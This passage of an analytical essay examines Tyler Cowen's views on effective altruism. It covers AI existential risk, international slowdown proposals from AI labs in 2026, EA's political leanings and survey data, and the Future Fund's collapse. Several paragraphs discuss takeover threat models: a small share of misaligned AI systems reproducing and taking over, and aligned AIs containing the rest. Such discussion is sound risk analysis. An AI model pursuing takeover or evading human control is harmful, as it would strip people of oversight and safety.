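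Cowen also concludes too quickly that because a global halt is impossible, AI development should go at full speed. A country that is ahead can use some of its lead to work on safety, and companies can agree to slow down without a world government. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is fairly pessimistic about international restraint but does not dismiss it, because political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world, and governments have made efforts on a similar scale before.

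### Alignment and the least safe system

Cowen then said that the people most worried about alignment had probably made AI riskier so far, by getting everyone to think about how it could do terrible things. He gave no example, but the best one may be Elon Musk. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, recounts how Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* alarmed Musk, who then set out to build AGI himself. Early warnings also brought talent and money to companies that now lead the race. Defenders answer that without those people the same companies would have appeared a little later and cared less about safety. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the warnings, so their net effect remains a guess.

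In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, blames sensational voices in 2023 and 2024 for a political backlash that left the issue of AI risk polarised. He thinks these warnings backfired because people stopped listening, whereas Cowen feared that warnings would give people dangerous ideas.

Cowen argued on technical grounds that AI alignment has to work in nearly every case. Success in 97 percent of cases would be phenomenal, he said, but the other 3 percent could reproduce and take over. If each system independently has a 97 percent chance of being safe, the chance that n systems are all safe is 0.97<sup>n</sup>, which is about 86 percent for five systems, 50 percent for 23 and 5 percent for 100.

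This assumes that the failures are independent. A million copies of one model will mostly share the same flaws, and a world with three or four leading models has far fewer independent chances of failure than a world with hundreds. The calculation also assumes that one bad system is enough to cause a catastrophe. If 97 percent of powerful AIs are on humanity's side, they might detect and contain the rest, though perhaps not if attacking is much easier than defending.

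On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Cowen compared the problem to handling dangerous pathogens, where the people to worry about are the sloppiest, and said they don't attend classes on alignment. When Patel noted that the leading American companies seemed to care about safety more than most, Cowen replied that less careful successors would arrive ten years later. But ten years is a long time to build defences. His argument also fits badly with going full steam ahead, because if the least safe developer decides the outcome, it makes sense to limit the number of developers and reduce the pressure on them.

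Cowen put all this conditionally, and told Patel that he did not believe the view of AI it rests on. By March 2023 he was also more favourable to alignment research. He supported constructive work and had funded some through Emergent Ventures. William Benzon, replying to the St Andrews talk in *Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI*, had already argued that one part of this research, finding out how neural networks work, is important even though he sees little danger of AI wiping out humanity.

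### Whether uncertainty is reassuring

In his March 2023 essay, Cowen added an argument that he had not used at St Andrews. He wrote that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press when it was new, and that nobody can foresee those of AI. He argued for "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is unlikely, including extinction. He also thought that people talk themselves into pessimism because destruction is easier to describe than the many ways a society might hold together.

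Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). The fallacy is to conclude that things will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. One could list a hundred things the aliens might want, but that wouldn't mean there was a 1 percent chance they would kill everyone, because the possibilities aren't equally likely. History doesn't settle the risk from AI either, because different comparisons suggest completely different base rates. No past invention has killed humanity, but more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced their predecessors. Alexander puts the chance of extinction from AI at 33 percent and complains that Cowen gives no number.

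Mowshowitz expects that if people create something smarter and faster than themselves that can copy itself and pursue goals, it will take control of the future in most scenarios. He rejects the idea that catastrophe is one specific scenario among many, and treats human survival as the outcome that needs a special explanation.

Alexander seems right that agnosticism cannot by itself produce a low probability. Agnosticism about AGI also conflicts with Cowen's other claims. He ranked AGI below nuclear war as a risk, which requires at least an upper limit on the danger from AGI, and he was willing to estimate the risk of war a thousand years ahead. He could answer that there are several decades of experience with nuclear weapons and none with AGI. That is a good reason to treat any estimate as uncertain, including Alexander's 33 percent, but not a reason to expect safety.

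Cowen's later statements are mostly about who leads in AI and how quickly society changes. In February 2026 he told Jake Sullivan and Jon Finer, on the podcast episode *AI With a Western Soul*, that the smartest AIs are very Western and arguably amount to "the biggest soft power win in all of human history". In March he published a column in The Free Press, "How to Lose the AI Arms Race", whose subheading warns that America's enemies won't put the brakes on AI. In a keynote that New Savanna posted in June, he predicted that AI would raise annual growth only from about 2 percent to about 2.5 percent because of human bottlenecks. This forecast is about adoption, and a dangerous system could do harm even if companies were slow to adopt it.

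Cowen has also been challenging people who worry about AI risk to turn their fears into investable predictions, according to Matthew Yglesias's *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* (2026). Yglesias replied that the investment advice he has had from such people is mostly bullish, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and that it paid off well. Its success shows that some of them understood how fast AI would advance, but it is poor evidence about extinction, which is hard to bet on because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings.

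### The forecasts against 2026

Cowen was right that no global halt would come, at least up to December 2026. Ferguson (2026), writing in June in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, described two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers, and saw little sign of an arms control agreement. Both governments have since moved to guard their technology. In October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, and in November a US rule began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

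Cowen did not anticipate that the people leading the AI race would ask to slow it down. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan 2026, *Pacing consensus*). He hoped for voluntary slowdowns and wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. Days later an Anthropic researcher resigned over the danger, and a colleague, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent (Smith 2026, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*). Amodei then published an essay calling on the leading labs to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic in giving independent evaluators the same access as employees (reply reproduced in Reece 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Musk was also favourable,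 but Goertzel notes that the Trump White House pushed back.

There are good reasons to doubt that much will come of this. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. On 30 November Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate, but argued that their proposed measure, how well a model predicts text, misses much of what makes models capable and would be easy to game. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI. None of these proposals is binding yet, and an agreement among American labs would leave out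 China, which was Cowen's point.

Still, these measures are the kind of middle course that Cowen left out when he framed the choice as either freezing everything or going full steam ahead. Even the chip controls, which look like the clearest support for his picture of a national race, could help with a slowdown. Amodei has argued that if China cannot buy the chips, the pace of AI no longer depends on competition between China and the United States, and a few Western labs could settle it among themselves.

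## Observations of the movement, its politics and its judgement

Cowen ended his prepared remarks by talking about the people in EA. He doubts that anyone can fully separate a movement from its philosophy. In his view "demographics is destiny", meaning that a movement gradually comes to reflect its members, whatever arguments it started with. He gave the example of libertarianism, which had a tight logical structure in the 1970s and a very sophisticated form in the work of the philosopher Robert Nozick. But many American libertarians were nerdy white men, and others were rural, gun-owning white men with particular grudges. Cowen thinks libertarianism evolved to suit them. He also said that ideas get simpler as they spread, so anyone judging a movement should ask whether they are ready for "the stupider version of the theory".

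The American effective altruists Cowen had met were young, very clever, highly educated, socially conscious and mostly from the coasts. To him, they were essentially the Democratic Party. He predicted that EA would become a branch of Democratic thinking that makes philanthropy a bit more global and effective, with existential risk as an odd extra that doesn't quite fit. This version of EA would be less philosophical and easier to sell, though he would not call it stupider. He didn't seem to mind this change much, and he admitted that his experience of the movement was limited.

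Cowen's description fits the party's educated professionals much better than the party as a whole, since many of its voters never went to college. Libertarianism is also only one example, and he chose it knowing how it turned out.

Cowen had raised the same worry in July on Conversations with Tyler, citing Conquest's Second Law, which holds that institutions not explicitly designed to be right-wing end up left-wing. He gave the Rockefeller, Ford and Pew foundations as examples and expected effective altruism to drift too. MacAskill asked what the mechanism was. He agreed that effective altruists tend to be very socially liberal and economically moderate, though nobody had selected them for those views, but guessed that inertia would keep the movement roughly where it was.

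### The prediction so far

In the 2024 EA Survey of 2,078 respondents, 70 percent placed themselves on the left or centre-left, 12 percent in the centre and 4.5 percent on the right, while 7 percent were libertarians. Cowen's observations of the movement are fairly accurate by this measure. He also told his St Andrews audience that he assumes at least an even chance that an effective altruist he meets for a meal is vegetarian or vegan. The survey's figure is 46 percent.

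EA leaned left long before Cowen made his prediction, so a left-leaning membership is not evidence of drift. The combined left and centre-left share fell from about 77 percent in 2022. Among respondents the survey could follow between rounds, 61 of the 228 who had called themselves left in 2022 had moved to the centre-left by 2024, and none had moved to the right. Of the 292 on the centre-left, 32 had moved to the centre and seven to the left. This looks more like MacAskill's inertia than Conquest's law, although someone who moves from the left to the centre-left may well be getting closer to the Democratic mainstream.

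One result weakly supports Cowen. About 85 percent of the people on the right or centre-right in 2022 could not be traced in 2024, against 75 percent of those on the left or centre-left. Conservatives may be leaving faster, but there were only 79 of them in 2022, and some may have skipped the survey. The sample was also international and self-selected, and the question was about left and right, so the result is weak evidence about American parties.

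American politics may be doing more than demographics to push EA towards the Democrats. *The World Keeps Spinning Faster* (2026), a post on the economics blog Economist Writing Every Day, recounts how the Trump administration responded to an Anthropic researcher's resignation over AI safety by insisting on moving forward with AI. The Department of War blamed effective altruists for trying to slow it down. The post suggests that this could turn EA from a "weird thing for nerds" into something people can do to oppose Trump.

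If that happens, Cowen will have correctly predicted the outcome but not how it would come about. He expected EA's concern with existential risk to fade as the movement became more Democratic. Instead, worry about AI risk has brought EA into conflict with a Republican administration.

A commenter on From the New World quoted Cowen's line about the Democratic Party in a discussion of why effective altruists had come to support regulating AI. Another commenter offered a simpler explanation, that the movement's older members had never opposed regulation in principle, but had doubted that good regulation was possible and changed their minds when the situation changed. Either explanation would account for the support, so the support is not evidence for one over the other.

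### Behaving like Mormons

Cowen's own evidence came mostly from one EA audience. He said he had recently told the group that they should be more religious, that many of them should be social conservatives, and that they should do a lot more to copy the Mormons. He wanted people to adopt these habits without government coercion. He admitted that he is always "like a troll" at such talks, though he only says things he believes. He was struck by how shocked everyone was, as if they had never heard the idea before. Afterwards a woman whispered to him that she was a social conservative and an effective altruist, and asked him not to tell anyone.

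Cowen was probably describing his conversation with Kelsey Piper at EA Global in Washington that September, listed as *Fireside chat*. An economist who attended wrote on Economist Writing Every Day that Cowen had told the audience to be voluntary social conservatives and "behave like Mormons". David Henderson, who watched the video, also noted on Econlib the advice to be like Mormons and give up alcohol. The match is not certain, because Cowen did not name the event and neither account mentions a shocked audience.

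The advice sounds milder in the attendee's notes. Cowen later said he mainly meant marrying young and not drinking, and the attendee doubted that he realised how many effective altruists already don't drink. Cowen also told the audience to be political independents, saying that both parties are terrible, which is at least a direct remedy for the drift he predicted. The shock he remembered suggests that effective altruists took social liberalism for granted, but it is weak evidence about where the movement is heading.

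Readers of the transcript on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about the purpose of the advice. One asked whether Cowen wanted EA to have more mass appeal. Another took him to mean that conservatives could accept EA's principles if nobody presented them as a left-wing cause. A third thought he had fertility in mind, since social conservatives have more children and a socially liberal movement that discourages births would lose out in the long run. This commenter explained the view without endorsing it. Someone else objected that people don't always keep the politics they grew up with, and that education tends to make social attitudes more liberal, so a movement with few children can still win by persuasion. The objector added that people who forecast an emerging majority can always say it will arrive at the next election.

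Cowen probably just meant that these habits make people's lives better. He said social conservatism is better for human welfare, and a commenter recalled a New York Times piece in which Cowen listed what he admired about Mormons: savings, mutual assistance, family values and no drug or alcohol abuse. Henderson took away the argument, which should appeal to altruists in particular, that moderate drinkers who give up alcohol also help the people around them who don't handle it well.

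Cowen and MacAskill came closest to a real argument about this when they discussed family life. MacAskill thought it was good to bring happy people into the world, and complained that those who avoid having children because of carbon emissions consider the harms but not the benefits. He did not plan to have children himself, because he had never felt drawn to it and thought he could do more good without them. Cowen asked why, if subsidising births is good, EA should not also oppose abortion. MacAskill answered that giving to charity is good too, but that doesn't mean the state should lock up people who don't give. Cowen avoids that objection by insisting on voluntary conservatism.

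Conservatives can also take up EA without giving up their politics. The EA group at Brigham Young University–Idaho is mostly conservative, though such a group is more likely at a Mormon university than almost anywhere else.

### The argument over Hanania's essay

In *Why EA Will Be Anti-Woke or Die*, the political writer Richard Hanania uses Cowen's point to make a much more combative argument. He thinks EA grew out of rationalism, an intellectual movement he defines as the belief that fewer topics should be taboo. In his account, EA was open-minded at first because new movements attract clever nonconformists, most of them men, but as it grew and diversified it began to absorb the taboos of educated Westerners about race and gender. He cites Cowen's point that EA tends to adopt the Democratic views of the people it recruits, and gives the example of EA's largest funder, Open Philanthropy,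 which had made a big bet on criminal justice reform. He concludes that EA must side openly with the opponents of "wokeness" or cease to be distinctive.

Hanania also claims that white and Asian men are the most successful in a free market of ideas because they are better than everyone else. When someone posted excerpts on the Forum, the post's score fell to −22, and much of the discussion was about claims like this. The leader of a local EA group promised to ban anyone who brought up such theories at a meeting, because one such conversation could permanently drive away many people the group wanted. A defender of the essay replied that calling an idea toxic is the same as calling it taboo, which was Hanania's point. But the group leader had also written that right-wing ideas could contribute plenty to EA, so the ban was not aimed at conservatism in general.

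Another commenter pasted in Cowen's passage, which supports Hanania less than the citation suggests. Cowen thought EA's existing members already resembled Democrats, and he did not blame the drift on women or minorities joining. He recommended sobriety and early marriage, not theories about race. The survey also fits poorly with Hanania's argument, since the share of men has been roughly flat since 2018 and the recent political shift has been towards the centre.

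A more useful exchange was about the drawbacks of belonging to a party coalition. One commenter recalled that in early 2020 people were reluctant to warn about covid in case it encouraged anti-Chinese racism, and thought that EA would have been much slower to see the danger if it had been part of the Democratic coalition. Another called this a straw man, since coalition members disagree all the time, most visibly during primaries. Members do disagree, but a small movement that depends on one party for its influence still has a reason to keep some opinions to itself.

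### Optimisation and institutions

In July, on Conversations with Tyler, Cowen had told MacAskill that perhaps his biggest difference with EA was about emphasis. He said that EA pushes people into discussions about optimisation, such as whether bed nets beat some other malaria programme, when it should be improving institutions and management everywhere. How well institutions work depends on culture, which is messy and hard to measure.

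MacAskill surprised Cowen by largely agreeing. He said that a movement full of people with scientific and technical training will be drawn to technological fixes and neglect "mushy things" like institutions and culture. His view of culture had changed over the previous few years as he read more history. But he defended technological fixes too. He said an engineered pandemic would be partly a political problem, because someone has to decide to release it, but early detection and germ-killing ultraviolet lighting might solve it anyway. He thought it was a straw man to say that effective altruists must always have a metric, since a person can try to do the most good without being able to measure it.

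An earlier part of the conversation illustrates Cowen's complaint. He asked what a skilled American lawyer could do for EA, and MacAskill suggested volunteering for effective nonprofits or working overtime and donating the pay. MacAskill offered ideas about institutions, including legal work against patent trolls and drafting a constitution for a future world government, only after Cowen pointed out that a lawyer can sue people and change the law.

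### What the Future Fund's failure says about forecasting

The Future Fund was Bankman-Fried's foundation for improving humanity's long-term prospects. MacAskill told Cowen in July that he had been helping to launch it, that it had moved about $140 million that year, and that he might continue working on it. The fund collapsed along with FTX in November.

Cowen argued in *A simple point about existential risk*, published on Marginal Revolution that month, that hardly anyone associated with the fund had seen the existential risk to the fund itself, though they were as close to it as anyone could be. He was therefore sceptical of their ability to predict existential risk in far more complex and distant systems. He added that many real sources of such risk come down to hubris and human frailty, and that he would generally rather invest in talent and good institutions than fine-tune predictions.

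In January 2023 about ten anonymous effective altruists quoted this remark by Cowen near the start of a critique of the movement of more than 20,000 words. They took it as evidence that EA was too homogeneous and hierarchical to notice its own blind spots. One critic called Cowen's point daft because he used "existential risk" for both the extinction of humanity and the failure of an organisation. Others quoted a parody by Scott Alexander in which a climatologist is wounded by a gunman, and a reporter asks why anyone should trust the climatologist's forecasts for 2200 when he could not predict a shooting in his own neighbourhood.

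Cowen's defenders answered that the argument works without the pun, as a point about general competence. They argued that a climate organisation that built its headquarters on a flood plain without insurance would deserve to lose some credibility, and that a flagship longtermist fund that lasted less than a year deserves to lose some for the same reason.

How much credibility it should lose is harder to say. One commenter imagined a forecaster who warns of a new "pigeon flu". Terrible forecasts of past pandemics would be a strong reason to ignore the warning, elementary mistakes in a statistics paper would be a weaker one, and being bad at video games would hardly matter. The commenter thought that missing the danger at FTX was most like the statistics mistakes. That seems about right, though the answer depends on how many good forecasters would also have missed the danger. Suppose, with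 invented numbers, that 80 percent of good forecasters of existential risk and 95 percent of bad ones would have missed it. Someone who was 50 percent confident that the fund's people were bad forecasters should then become about 54 percent confident. A high figure for good forecasters is reasonable, because professional investors such as Sequoia Capital missed the danger too.

Another commenter pointed out that nobody at the fund had made a bad forecast about FTX, because they never asked the question. On this view, Cowen should have warned that EA's list of dangers to humanity may be incomplete. Toby Ord had already allowed for this, putting the risk from unforeseen human-made causes at about 1 in 30 over the next century. The commenter also noted that the fund had run a competition for project ideas, so anyone, including Cowen, could have proposed an investigation of FTX and won some easy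 money.

However, a pseudonymous entry in an EA criticism contest had warned of the ethical and political risks of taking money from crypto billionaires like Bankman-Fried. It won no prize. Readers heavily downvoted a related comment that gave reasons to be wary of him, and its author eventually deleted it. The problem seems to have been more that people ignored warnings than that they were unable to forecast.

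The critic who had called Cowen's point daft similarly concluded that EA had badly managed the risks of working with Bankman-Fried. But he argued that everyone already agreed about that, and that it had no bearing on whether EA's research on existential risk was sound. The anonymous authors replied that treating the two as separate was part of the problem. Simply mapping what the movement depended on would have revealed its exposure to FTX, and the crash reduced how much existential risk research would get done. They are right that the two are connected, but the connection affects how much research people can do, not whether existing research is correct. Cowen's July complaint about institutions and management explains the failure better than his November argument about prediction.

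The authors wanted more diversity "essentially along all dimensions". The critic observed that people who say this seldom ask for more Trump supporters or religious fundamentalists, and the authors conceded that they had overstated the point. The critic also suspected everyone of using the collapse to promote an agenda they already had, economic progress for Cowen and left-wing environmentalism for the authors. The authors said that few of them identified with that label.

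### Small and extreme communities

According to Hartree, Cowen praised EA in the questions after the talk as a valuable package of "truths, half-truths & generative mistakes". He said that small extremist communities can create great value if they are extreme on the right dimensions and do not get too big. Hartree compares this with Nietzsche's view that Platonism was an error that had left Europe with a productive tension. Hartree's summary also describes EA as a competitor to religious traditions and the latest evolution of Christian values. This description is not in the prepared remarks, so it may also come from the questions.

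Cowen's remark about size is hard to reconcile with his prediction. He was fairly relaxed about EA becoming a milder branch of Democratic thinking that is easier to sell, but if EA is valuable partly because it is small and extreme, that kind of success would destroy much of what he admires in it. The Mormons may be a better model for EA than he said, since they have grown to many millions while keeping habits that most of their neighbours find strange.
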